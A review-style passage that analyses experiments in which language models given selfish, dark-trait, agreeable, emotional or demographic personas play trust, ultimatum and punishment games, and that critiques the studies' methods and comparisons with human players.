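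GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that receivers would return less than people do on average. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had two peaks, so their averages describe them poorly.

However, these are predictions about other players. The prompt asks the model to imagine that it is a behavioural economist, and a model could be cynical about receivers while being generous itself. Yan and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4.1 play as the receiver after seeing one earlier exchange. Its expectation, combined with that exchange, predicted its own returns with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation was already 0.79 when the researchers assumed that the model considered every return rate equally likely. Most of the predictive power apparently came from the earlier exchange, which suggests that GPT-4.1 was largely copying what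 another receiver had done.

Yan and colleagues also gave personas to the sender. GPT-4.1 predicted that receivers would return about 18 per cent to a sender described as neither warm nor competent, and about 45 per cent to one described as both. Warmth mattered far more than competence, which added less than 2 percentage points on its own. The model evidently predicts that people will repay a kind sender more generously, but the kindness here is part of the sender's reputation, not something the sender showed in the game.

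Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, gave the persona to the receiver. Their system prompt described a player with a trait score, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5". The model then played a banker who held $150 after an investor had sent $50, and decided how much to return. In the instructions, the researchers told the model that each player's goal was to earn more. They collected ten answers at each altruism level from each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

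With reasoning switched off, all five models returned more as the altruism score rose. Less altruistic personas therefore still repay less in models from 2026, as they did in the early chatbots, at least without reasoning. The 1,570 human players in the same position returned an average of $59.40, or about 40 per cent, but varied widely, with a standard deviation of $39.50.

Part of this effect might come from having a score in the prompt, whatever trait it measures. When Jackson and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 scores for irrelevant traits, such as fondness for the smell of old books, its choices also varied enough to match individual people's choices better than they did under the default prompt. But returns moved in the same direction in five models from three companies, which an arbitrary reaction to numbers would be unlikely to cause.

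The altruism score also raised giving in the dictator game in all five models. It therefore increased *g*, the part of the return that doesn't depend on the sender's trust, but may have left *k* unchanged. Because every banker held $150, the experiment can't show whether a low score makes a model less responsive to larger investments.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) let the amounts vary, and simulated players sent and returned increasing amounts of money over seven rounds. Receivers who always returned the same share would also have returned more money each time they were sent more.

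The questionnaire for people in *Twin-2K-500* (2025) already contains a better test. Each receiver states how much she would return for every amount the sender might transfer, from $5, which gives her $15, down. The published score averages the percentages returned, which hides any tendency to repay greater trust at a higher rate, but the separate answers would show it. Researchers could put the same questions to a model with and without a selfish persona, and also ask it to divide the same sums in a dictator game. The difference between its answers in the two games would estimate *k* at each level of trust.

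## Do selfish or dark personalities make a model punish unfair offers?

A selfish receiver in the trust game gains by keeping what a partner sent. Selfishness has a less obvious effect on retaliation, because punishing someone usually costs money. A responder in the ultimatum game who cares only about her own payoff will accept €8 out of €40.

She will reject the offer only if she values the proposer's loss. Suppose that each euro the proposer loses is worth *s* euros to her. Rejecting costs her €8 and costs the proposer €32, so she rejects if

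32*s* > 8, or *s* > 0.25

Greed alone leaves *s* at zero, so a prompt that makes a model greedier should make it accept unfair offers. Resentment of unfair treatment can push *s* above 0.25, and so can a desire to hurt people, so a prompt that makes a model crueller should make it reject them. Many "selfish" personas combine greed and cruelty.

### Dark personalities in people

The Dark Factor of Personality, or D, is the tendency shared by narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and similar traits. People high in D pursue their own interests while ignoring, accepting or maliciously causing losses to others, and they hold beliefs that justify doing so. Psychologists measure D with a 70-item questionnaire that deliberately combines greed and cruelty. It includes items on selfish pleasure and on whether respondents forgive those who wrong them, so a high score can reflect greed, a readiness to retaliate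 or both.

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models personas at five levels of D and compared their choices with those of 4,166 people. The article contradicts itself about the human results. Its introduction states that people with higher D were more willing to accept an 80:20 split in the proposer's favour, but its results section states that they rejected such splits more often.

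The results section is right. In the human study that the article cites, 2,087 people imagined that a stranger had proposed to keep €32 and give them €8. About 81 per cent accepted, but each one-standard-deviation increase in D multiplied the odds of accepting by 0.40. Such an increase would lower an 80 per cent chance of accepting to about 61 per cent. Ferraz and colleagues describe this odds ratio as "higher acceptance of unfair offers", but a ratio below 1 means lower acceptance.

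The error affected the hypothesis that darker personas would accept more unfair offers. Pure self-interest also predicts this, but people with dark personalities accepted fewer.

The strength of D's effect on real decisions is less certain. The money was imaginary, and earlier research found that dark traits have larger effects when the stakes aren't real. The participants were also visitors to a website that gives people feedback on their own dark traits, so they may not be typical. An earlier meta-analysis found no reliable link between individual dark traits, such as narcissism, and responders' decisions in the ultimatum game. This may be because greed and vengefulness push a responder in opposite directions.

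The Uncostly Retaliation Game, from *The two faces of cooperation* (Hilbig, Thielmann and colleagues, 2016), removes this conflict by fixing the responder's own payoff. She decides only how much of the proposer's money to destroy. A greedy responder has no reason to forgive or to punish, but any *s* above zero makes punishment worthwhile.

| What the responder cares about | Rejects €8 in the ultimatum game? | Destroys the proposer's money when it costs nothing? |
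|---|---|---|
| Only her own money | No | No reason to do so |
| Punishing unfairness | If it is worth more than €8 to her | Yes, after an unfair split |
| Hurting people | If it is worth more than €8 to her | Yes, after any split |

In the human study of D, participants played this game with a proposer who had kept €30 and given them €10. Most participants (71 per cent) left the proposer's money alone. Another 16 per cent destroyed €20, which left both players with €10, so they may have wanted equality more than revenge. In a second version, participants could destroy either all €30 or nothing. In both versions, people with higher D were less likely to leave the money alone, which supports the view that they reject unfair offers to harm the proposer.

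Neither game shows that the harm depends on the unfair offer, because every responder faced an unfair proposer. In these games, a person who would hurt anybody makes the same choices as one who only punishes unfairness, but only the second is retaliating by the definitions used here. Offering some responders an equal split would distinguish them.

### Seventeen models at five levels of darkness

Ferraz and colleagues used only the ultimatum game. They tested 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. The mildest persona, D1, puts fairness and cooperation ahead of personal gain. D3 balances its own interests against other people's. D5 "ruthlessly" pursues its own interests, is willing to harm others for personal gain and may enjoy their suffering. Unlike personas with explicit instructions to take revenge, none of these includes instructions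 on how to treat someone who has been unfair.

As proposers, the models chose between splitting €40 equally and keeping €32. As responders, they accepted or rejected an offer of €8. Each model made 1,000 decisions in each role with each persona, and 1,000 in each role with no persona, at each of two temperature settings. The models made more than 400,000 decisions in total. Temperature made almost no difference.

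| Persona | Fair offers | Unfair offer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 70% | about 82% |
| D1 | 91% | 69% |
| D2 | 77% | about 78% |
| D3 | 42% | 92% |
| D4 | 18% | 86% |
| D5 | 17% | 75% |

The acceptance rate for D2 is calculated from the overall average of 80 per cent. The no-persona figures come from comparing the journal article's totals with those in an earlier working paper, *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* by Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), whose totals also include the runs without a persona.

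Those runs are not a clean baseline because the prompt gave proposers a goal by telling them to consider only their payoff and the chance of acceptance. The working paper prints the same text for responders, who had no proposal to make. Unless that is a printing error, the 82 per cent doesn't measure acceptance.

The fall in fair offers from 91 to 17 per cent is large, but a proposer's opening offer doesn't measure reciprocity. The fall isn't purely a change in generosity either, because a proposer who offers half may be kind or may see a high risk that a lower offer would be rejected. If responders always accept an equal split, trying to keep €32 pays more on average than keeping €20 whenever the chance of acceptance is above 62.5 per cent (20/32).

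People's offers also became less fair as D rose, from 90 per cent fair in the lowest of five groups to 34 per cent in the highest. The drop was about a third steeper in the models. Overall, 49 per cent of the models' offers were fair, compared with 81 per cent of people's, and Ferraz and colleagues infer that the models are more selfish by default. But they assigned the five personas in equal numbers, so most of that selfishness came from the prompts. With the mildest persona, the models made fair offers about as often as the least dark people did.

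The similarity between the overall acceptance rates, 80 per cent for models and 81 per cent for people, is also a coincidence. From the lowest to the highest level of D, people's acceptance fell by 76 percentage points, while the models' rose by about 6.

### Why the average responder is misleading

The models' average acceptance rate rose from 69 per cent at D1 to 92 per cent at D3, then fell to 75 per cent at D5, but few individual models can have followed this pattern. Five accepted every offer at every level, so the personas had no visible effect on them. Another five rejected the offer more often than not even at D1, and Qwen 2.5 began to do so at D4. The remaining six accepted at least half the time at every level.

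Rejection was therefore most common at the two ends of the scale, possibly for different reasons. D1 values fairness, which gives it a reason to punish an unfair split. D5 may enjoy suffering, so it may reject the offer to make the proposer lose €32. D3 has neither motive as strongly and behaved most like someone who just wants the €8. If so, moderate selfishness makes a model less likely to punish than a strong concern for fairness does, and cruelty partly reverses this effect.

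The size of each drop fits this account. Acceptance fell by about 6 points from D3 to D4, where the persona becomes willing to exploit others, and by about 10 points from D4 to D5, where the prompt first mentions enjoying their suffering. The evidence is indirect, because the descriptions also differ in other ways. Running D5 with and without the words about suffering would test this account directly.

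Ferraz and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation in choices each factor explained.

| Source of variation | Proposers | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 37% | 4% |
| Model | 23% | 42% |
| Persona's effect differing between models | 22% | 26% |

The 4 per cent is the persona's average effect across all the models. If a persona makes one model accept more offers and another accept fewer, the two effects cancel out in the first row and appear in the last one. Among responders, the figure in the last row is more than six times the figure in the first, so the personas did change some models' willingness to punish, but not in a consistent direction.

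The correlation between D and acceptance varied just as widely across models. For Qwen 2.5 it was −0.69, so darker personas punished much more, as darker people do. Across the 12 models whose choices varied at all, the average was +0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.40. A single model's results are therefore weak evidence of how dark personas affect responders in general.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) also found that models play the ultimatum game differently from one another, but predictably once the stakes and the type of opponent are known. Ferraz and colleagues tested only one stake and one unfair offer, so a persona that changes nothing when €8 is at risk might still have an effect when the offer is much smaller.

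Using only one offer also makes high rejection rates hard to interpret. An uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted the offer only about 20 per cent of the time across the five personas. It may have been punishing unfairness, but without a fair offer for comparison, it could equally have been rejecting most offers regardless of fairness.

Ferraz and colleagues ran a smaller check with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, collecting 200 decisions from each model in each role. Both models always made fair offers at D1 and D2 and never at D3 or above. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every time, so its persona made no difference, at least for this offer. GPT-4.1's darker personas tended to punish more, with a correlation of −0.29 between D and acceptance, but it switched erratically between accepting and rejecting as D rose.

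### What the models wrote about their choices

After each decision, the models wrote a justification of one or two sentences. Ferraz and colleagues counted how often certain words appeared in these justifications. Between D1 and D5, the share containing "fairness" fell from 89 to 9 per cent, and the share containing "cooperation" fell from 62 to 0.2 per cent. The share containing "gain" rose from 30 to 73 per cent. These shifts appeared in both roles, even though responders' choices changed much less than proposers' did.

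Proposers' self-interested language and selfish offers rose together across the levels of D, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation between responders' language and decisions was only 0.37. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models process the personality and reason accordingly, but that something in their training stops the personality from changing what they do.

The word counts are weak evidence of reasoning. The D1 description contains the words "fairness" and "cooperation", and the D5 description contains "personal gain", so a model could produce most of these shifts by repeating its prompt. The prompt also required the models to give the decision first and to base the justification on their personality. Because a language model generates text in order, the justification came too late to influence the choice unless the model had reasoned before answering.

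The unchanged choices can be consistent with the changed words. A cooperative responder can accept €8 to avoid conflict, and a ruthless one can accept because €8 is better than nothing, so GPT-5.1 could play both characters convincingly and still accept every time. Accepting would be out of character only for a persona that cares about punishing the proposer, and the prompts largely leave unspecified whether these personas do.

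### Do explicit payoffs explain the difference?

Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality matters more when a situation is ambiguous. A proposer has to guess how the other player will react, while a responder only has to choose between €8 and nothing. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, whose personalities tend to affect their behaviour less when a situation strongly favours one action.

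But explicit payoffs alone don't prevent personality from affecting whether people punish. The payoffs were just as explicit for people who played this same game, and D predicted responders' choices at least as strongly as proposers'. Each standard deviation increase in D multiplied the odds of accepting by 0.40 and the odds of making a fair offer by 0.51.

Differences between the two roles' prompts may explain part of the gap. In the working paper, the proposer's prompt ends with a sample answer in which a player with a low D chooses the equal split because it values fairness. The responder's prompt has no such example of how to turn the persona into a choice.

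In a second experiment, Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the personas for five of the models to spell out what each persona thinks about the offer. The new D1 feels compelled to answer unfair treatment "even if it costs you". The new D5 sees "no value in costly punishment" and considers €8 objectively better than €0. The prompt also reminded every responder that this was its only chance to punish the proposer's greed.

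With the new descriptions, the correlation between D and acceptance in these models moved from −0.29 to +0.46. The payoffs were the same, so they can't have been what kept responders' choices from changing earlier. However, the new descriptions nearly dictate the decision, so this is better evidence that models follow instructions than that selfishness makes them forgiving.

The rewritten prompts made responders more sensitive to personality, yet moved all five models further from human acceptance rates. Ferraz and colleagues treat this as a paradox, but it happened because the prompts instructed dark personas to do the opposite of what dark people do, and the models followed those instructions. The correlation in people was −0.31, almost the same as in these five models under the original prompts.

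The close match under the original prompts shows that ordinary descriptions of a dark personality can increase punishment in some models. Models in general may not imitate people with dark personalities well, since the researchers had picked the five to cover a range of behaviour, and the average correlation in the larger group was slightly positive.

*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) also found that personas can influence responders. Personas based on data about how individual people behaved in experiments brought models' play in the ultimatum game closer to people's, particularly among responders. A model may be better able to predict whether a person would punish an unfair offer from their past behaviour than from a general description of selfishness.

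### Does safety training explain the fall in acceptance?

Ferraz and colleagues suggest another cause for the fall in acceptance after D3. Developers train many models to avoid harmful behaviour, and this safety training may counteract the most selfish personas. If accepting €8 is the selfish choice, the model would then reject the offer more often.

The proposers' behaviour counts against safety training as the explanation, because the training would have to curb selfishness in responders but not in proposers. At the darkest levels, 12 of the 17 models kept €32 as proposers more than 99 per cent of the time, although keeping €32 is at least as selfish as accepting €8.

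The uncensored Llama 2 accepted least often of all 17 models, which also doesn't fit the idea that safety training causes the rejections. Developers make "uncensored" models to refuse fewer requests, so if that idea were right, it should have accepted more often than the others. But this is only one old model, and its overall rate doesn't show what happened at D5, so it can't settle the question.

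The explanation also depends on which choice counts as harmful in training. Rejecting the offer takes €32 from another person, so a model trained to avoid harm might accept. In that case, the extra rejections at D5 would mean that the persona's effect outweighed the training's. One could test this by comparing the same model before and after safety training, with the same dark persona and both fair and unfair offers.

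### Agreeable and open responders

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, varied two of the Big Five traits, agreeableness and openness. Their seven models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A proposer offered the model different shares of $10, and the model accepted or rejected each offer.

The researchers created nine levels of each trait by adding qualifiers to a list of adjectives associated with it, from "extremely" at either end to "a bit" near the middle. They ran each combination of model, trait level and offer 50 times. Including both low and high offers makes it easier to tell a responder that punishes unfairness from one that rejects everything.

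Without a persona, GPT-3.5 rejected more often than people did at every offer above zero, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected less often. The other four models were closer to people, but they switched more abruptly than people did from rejecting low offers to accepting higher ones.

To summarise the effect of each persona, the researchers fitted the equation

acceptance = Θ_trait + Θ_offer × offer + constant

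where Θ_trait has a separate value for each of the nine levels. A higher value means that the persona accepts more often after allowing for the size of the offer. The equation assumes that a persona changes acceptance by the same amount at every offer. That is a rough fit for models that switch abruptly, because a persona may move the switching point by a dollar or two and change nothing elsewhere. A small average effect can therefore hide a complete reversal at one offer.

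Higher agreeableness generally made models accept unfair offers more often, as it does in the human data used for comparison. Higher openness made every model accept them less often, although more open people accept them more often. Both human comparisons come from a single 2007 doctoral dissertation, so the evidence that openness has opposite effects in models and people is only as strong as that study.

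Turning up a trait did not always strengthen its effect, and only GPT-4 moved steadily in one direction. In GPT-4o-mini, for example, the trend for agreeableness reversed between levels 5 and 7, and in GPT-4o the trend for openness reversed between levels 1 and 2. Some of these reversals may be chance, since an acceptance rate based on 50 runs can have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Even so, a developer who wants a slightly more forgiving model can't rely on raising its agreeableness by one level.

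Agreeable personas made models more accepting, while D1, the mildest dark persona, made them less accepting on average than D3 did. The personas' wording may explain this. D1 puts fairness first, and a fair-minded responder may want to punish an unfair split, whereas an agreeable responder is more likely to let it go. The title of Hilbig and colleagues' article also links agreeableness in people to forgiveness rather than retaliation.

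Models prompted to be agreeable might accept unfair offers because rejection would hurt the proposer, rather than out of forgiveness. Zakazov and colleagues also simulated the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter orders a participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The most agreeable versions of GPT-4o all stopped before 315 volts, the level at which the victim pounds on the wall. More agreeable people tend to give stronger shocks, but the prompt apparently made the models kinder rather than more obedient.

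The researchers repeated the ultimatum game on GPT-4o-mini with five ways of introducing the persona. Four asked the model to imagine being a person with the given traits, and the fifth asked it to consider such a person. The results were largely the same, and openness still lowered acceptance. In the agreeableness runs, the model accepted only offers above $2 under the fifth version, but the persona still shifted its choices in the same direction. All five versions used the same trait descriptions, so particular adjectives could still have caused the openness result.

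Zakazov and colleagues also compared the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o in the Milgram experiment, but not in the ultimatum game. The later version was less willing to give shocks and responded much more strongly to the most agreeable persona. They attribute the difference to training after pretraining. An update could also change how the same persona responds to unfair offers.

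## Can a prompt make a model vengeful or forgiving?

Most persona experiments describe a character's greed, cruelty or kindness and leave the model to infer how that character would treat someone who wronged it. A prompt can also target retaliation directly, by telling the model that it holds grudges, is angry or forgives easily.

Few researchers have compared vengeful or forgiving prompts with a baseline. Ferraz and colleagues came close when they rewrote their ultimatum-game personas, describing one as compelled to respond to unfair treatment at its own expense. The models largely followed the new wording. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used forgiving and unforgiving prompts to build a steering vector, which could make a model sound forgiving without making it behave that way. Testing a tit-for-tat persona would be even less informative, because the prompt dictates every response.

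More evidence comes from experiments that changed what the model believed about its partner without changing the model's character, or that recorded the emotions the model reported.

### Forgiving a partner who makes mistakes

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against scripted partners. They called the moves F and J so the names wouldn't hint at which one was cooperative. One scripted partner defected in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round. The result was the same when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, or stated the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points.

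A greedy player would make the same moves as one holding a grudge. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates in the first round and then defects for nine rounds against this partner earns 45 points, while one who goes back to cooperating from the third round earns 29. The partner never retaliates, so a player who wants points has no reason to start cooperating again.

Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. Because it defected in the first round, before the other player had done anything, its behavior is easier to explain as exploitation than as revenge.

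In another version, they told GPT-4 that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, because people forgive more readily when they know a partner is fallible. GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three.

The timing suggests that GPT-4 still retaliated. Its partner defected in round one and cooperated in round two. GPT-4 apparently defected in response, then returned to cooperation after its partner cooperated, just as tit-for-tat does. The added sentence made the retaliation shorter.

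The sentence about mistakes changed what GPT-4 had reason to believe about its partner, and a belief of this kind can change behaviour without any change in disposition. Suppose that 10 per cent of partners are hostile and always defect, while the rest mean to cooperate but defect by accident with probability *e*. After one defection, the chance that the partner is hostile is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*e*)

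The partner is certainly hostile if accidents never happen, but only about 53 per cent likely to be hostile if they happen 10 per cent of the time. A player that wants to punish only hostile partners would be much more hesitant in the second case, even though it would be equally vengeful in both.

A forgiving persona is supposed to change how a model responds to a defection even when its belief about why the other player defected stays the same. Researchers could distinguish this from a change in belief by telling the model that the defection was deliberate. A forgiving model should still return to cooperation, whereas a model that was only allowing for accidents should not. For the same reason, a deployer who adds a line about honest mistakes to the prompt shouldn't expect it to make a model lenient towards an obvious cheat.

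Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, at temperature 0, where its answers hardly vary. Their result therefore describes one course of play, not how often the model forgives. An apology might also lead a model to reinterpret a defection. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines how agents' apologies and offers of compensation relate to their later cooperation, which earlier studies had not established, according to the paper.

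### Punishing without retaliating

A model can punish often without retaliating. If it punishes 85 per cent of the time whether or not anyone has treated it badly, it isn't responding to the bad treatment. A model that punishes 20 per cent of the time after bad treatment and 5 per cent otherwise does retaliate, although it seems much milder.

*LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested six language models on the board game Ludo, in which players race their pieces around a board and can capture an opponent's. The models chose moves from identical positions, with and without a statement that an opponent had recently captured one of their pieces. Qwen-Plus changed its decision 33 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-Chat 20 per cent, while the other four each changed theirs at most 6 per cent of the time.

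Two of the stable models, Scout and Gemma, made the retaliatory move in 81 to 88 per cent of cases whether or not the prompt mentioned the capture. The moves may simply have been good ones, though without the comparison these models would look like the most vengeful in the study. Qwen-Plus changed its decisions most when the prompt mentioned the capture, but this doesn't prove that it was retaliating, because the measure counts every changed decision, including changes away from retaliation. Some decisions might also have changed anyway if the model's answers were partly random.

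Similar doubts apply to *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024), which gave bargaining agents Big Five personas. In a six-round game, a player who refused the final offer got nothing, so a self-interested player would accept almost anything. The agents refused it 49.2 per cent of the time, behaviour the study describes as vindictive. But that overall rate doesn't show whether they refused stingy offers more often than generous ones.

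Personas low in agreeableness or openness seemed to behave more rationally in this game. The openness result agrees with Zakazov and colleagues' ultimatum games, in which less open personas accepted more unfair offers. The agreeableness result conflicts with theirs, since less agreeable personas generally accepted fewer. A disagreeable character could plausibly refuse an unfair offer out of spite or accept it out of greed.

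### Who gets punished in a group

Teo (2026) looked for retaliation in a group game with costly punishment. The paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, is a working draft from June 2026. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The rules were essentially the same as in Fehr and Gächter's group game, with four players who each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. None of the players had a persona, so the results describe the models' own tendencies.

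The second and third columns below show how punishment changed with each extra token the target contributed. A positive number means generous players received more punishment. The last column shows the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next.

| Model size | All rounds | Round 1 only | Received and dealt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
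| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

High contributors drew more punishment at three of the six sizes. Some people also punish generous group members, and one explanation is that free riders who have lost tokens take revenge on the cooperators who probably punished them. If the models were doing this, those that received more punishment should have dealt more in the next round. The correlations between punishment received and punishment dealt are all close to zero, and Teo concludes that the models were not retaliating.

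The first-round results support this conclusion for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models. They punished high contributors most heavily in that round, before anyone had been punished, so they can't have been taking revenge. But this argument fails for the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished high contributors less in the first round and more over the whole game.

The near-zero correlations are much weaker evidence than they seem, because the models had little chance to retaliate in the game. The punishment prompt, as Teo prints it, lists what each member contributed in the current round but not how much punishment the model has received, and punishers stay anonymous. A model might have noticed lower earnings when it next chose a contribution, but the punishment prompt did not repeat them. Even a model with a strongly vengeful persona could hardly have retaliated for a punishment that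 the prompt didn't show.

Missing data may have weakened the correlations further. When the program that read the models' answers couldn't find a number, it recorded zero punishment. Teo argues that these false zeros have little effect on the slopes and correlations, but zeros scattered at random would pull both towards zero and could hide a weak tendency to retaliate. A better test would tell each model who had punished it and by how much, and vary that information while keeping everyone's contributions the same.

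Punishment also failed to encourage cooperation. People contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round when the game allows punishment, but these models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 fewer. Players who can't see that they have lost tokens, or why, have little reason to change their behaviour.

Teo also presented the same sanction under four names: "punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points". The effect of the name on final contributions differed by model size. The 14-billion model contributed 10.70 tokens under "punishment" and 5.92 under "points", while the 7-billion model contributed least under "punishment" (12.57) and most under "fee" (16.03). The harsher word therefore didn't consistently raise contributions, as a threat should, or lower them, as a provocation should.

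These figures measure how much the models contributed, so they don't show whether a harsher name makes a model punish more. The wording did change who got punished, and Teo treats the tendency to punish high contributors as needing replication.

### Telling a model that it is angry

People often punish because they are angry, so an angry persona might make a model retaliate too. Several earlier studies found that models behave differently after an instruction such as "you are angry". *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that such instructions are a poor substitute for the way emotion arises in real situations, where the evidence is indirect and spread across a long story. The word "angry" also implies how the character should act, so a model could punish more just because it recognises the role.

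Lin and colleagues used steering vectors. They collected short descriptions of events that had made people angry, joyful, afraid, disgusted, sad or surprised. For each emotion, they compared the model's internal activations on those descriptions with its activations on the others. They then added the resulting vector while the model made decisions in seven kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. The emotions shifted the models' choices inconsistently. Some models barely responded, and others moved in the opposite direction from people.

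The intervention may not always have produced the intended emotion. To check, the researchers steered Qwen 2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to name their current emotion. Steering towards anger made "anger" the most likely answer at 14 to 29 of the 88 layers tested, depending on the strength. Steering towards fear made "fear" the most likely answer at no more than seven. The main experiments steered many layers at once, which may have worked better, but the check is weak evidence that steering towards fear produced a fear-like state.

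### Reported emotion and third-party punishment

Liu and colleagues tested four models in a third-party punishment game, in which the model could pay to punish a player who had divided 30 points with someone else. They matched each of 1,017 people with one simulated player per model, for 4,068 in all. The personas included the person's scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice, but did not tell the model what to feel. Each simulated player made 60 decisions, covering six splits at ten different costs, and the other two players were new each time.

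The players rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were, from −100 to 100, before and after each decision. The last column below gives the correlation between pleasantness before the decision and punishment, for unfair splits only and adjusted for the cost of punishing.

| | Punished, with persona | Punished, no persona | Pleasantness and punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | | −0.19 |
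| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 85% | −0.10 |
| o3-mini | 68% | 75% | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 83% | −0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 83% | −0.62 |

Fifty of the 60 splits were unfair, so a player who punished every unfair split and no equal one would punish 83 per cent of the time. Without personas, both DeepSeek models punished at that rate. GPT-3.5 punished more often, so it must have punished some equal splits. It also reported unpleasant emotions after equal splits. Much of its punishment therefore can't have been a response to unfairness.

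The instructions said that a 15–15 split might be fair and that other splits were "not absolutely fair". This wording may have encouraged the models to treat all unfair splits alike, which could help explain why punishment jumped as soon as the divider kept 16 points.

On average, the personas lowered punishment by 7 percentage points in o3-mini and 4 in DeepSeek-R1, and hardly changed it in the other two models. They had a larger effect on how much the simulated players differed from one another. In o3-mini, the standard deviation of individual punishment rates rose from 3 percentage points without personas to 18 with them, close to the 21 among people. It seems a detailed persona can make one copy of a model much more punitive than another, even when the average barely changes. Traits were also more strongly linked to punishment in the models than in people, so the models may exaggerate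 how well a trait predicts punishment.

Reported emotion predicted punishment in every group, and more strongly in three of the models than in people. Emotional intensity also correlated more strongly with punishment in o3-mini (0.69) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.62) than in people (0.19). These links don't prove that the emotion led to the punishment, because a persona described as highly sensitive to injustice could produce both a report of unpleasant emotion and a decision to punish.

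Liu and colleagues tested for a causal effect by removing the emotion questions, and the models punished less. Asking people about their emotions roughly doubled their odds of punishing. The effect was about the same in o3-mini and larger in the other three models. The models gave the emotion rating before the choice in their answers, so the rating could influence the choice, unlike the justifications that Ferraz and colleagues collected after their models had decided.

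However, the prompt that asked for emotion ratings included a sample answer in which a player rated their emotion at −33 after seeing the split, punished the divider and then rated it at 24. Three of the four models followed the same pattern, rating their emotions as unpleasant before they punished and more pleasant afterwards. The prompt without emotion questions also used punishment as its sample choice, but did not link it to a bad mood or to relief. Some of the apparent effect of emotion may therefore come from models copying the example.

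The researchers tested whether entering any numbers makes people punish more by giving some of them arithmetic questions instead. People punished more after rating their emotions than after doing arithmetic. The researchers did not run this test on the models. Doing so, with sample answers that sometimes accept the split, would show how much of the effect depends on emotion.

Even if the emotion ratings do drive punishment, they may not make it more retaliatory, because the model is an observer whom nobody has mistreated. After DeepSeek-R1 had punished someone in one round, its written reasoning in the next contained more negative language, which predicted further punishment. People did not show this escalation. Every round involved new players, so any extra punishment fell on someone who had no part in the earlier rounds.

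## Do demographic personas change reciprocity?

A demographic persona supplies only facts about a person, such as a name, age, sex, job and country. Unlike a vengeful prompt, the description "a 40-year-old nurse from Leeds" does not specify how to treat someone who has been generous or unfair. If it changes the model's choices, the change must come from associations the model learned in training, such as a link between nursing and kindness.

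Besides giving the model a persona whose traits might change its disposition, a prompt can describe the partner's traits. Demographic details in either description affect reciprocity only if they change how the model responds to the same behavior. If a model gives more to women than to men before either has done anything, it is treating the groups differently but not reciprocating.

### Fifty-three biographies

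Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had GPT-4 write 53 personas from a template, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. Several models then played trust games as these personas. The biographies also describe personality as well as demographics. The police officer has "a strong sense of justice" and the paediatrician is "compassionate and caring", so any difference between the two could come from those words rather than their jobs.

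Most of the experiments measured how much the persona sent. With $10 to divide, GPT-4's personas sent an average of $6.90 when the receiver could return money and $6.30 when the receiver could not. People sent $6.00 and $3.60, respectively. The prospect of repayment added $2.40 to what people sent but only $0.60 to what GPT-4's personas sent. The rest of the personas' giving looks like unconditional generosity.

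Money is returned only in the repeated game, which 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas played. In 14 pairs, the receiver usually sent back more than the sender had risked, and in 14 pairs the share returned stayed roughly constant. In one pair, the sender raised the amount she sent from $7 to $8, and the receiver returned exactly half of the tripled money both times. The receiver described this in writing as reciprocating trust, but someone who always splits money equally would have made the same choices. Every player had a persona, so the game has no baseline without personas.

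### The partner's sex and the player's own

Xie and colleagues changed the partner's sex by replacing "player" with "male player" or "female player" in the instructions. Compared with a partner of unstated sex, GPT-4 sent women $0.55 more and men $0.21 less, a gap of $0.76. Most of the other models also sent women more. The amounts also varied with the partner's race.

GPT-4 may have expected women to repay more, or it may simply have been more generous to them. The word "female" may also have suggested to the model that the experiment was about gender. An expectation that women repay more would be wrong about people. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), the three-chatbot study of selfish personas, cites a meta-analysis that found no difference between men and women in trustworthiness.

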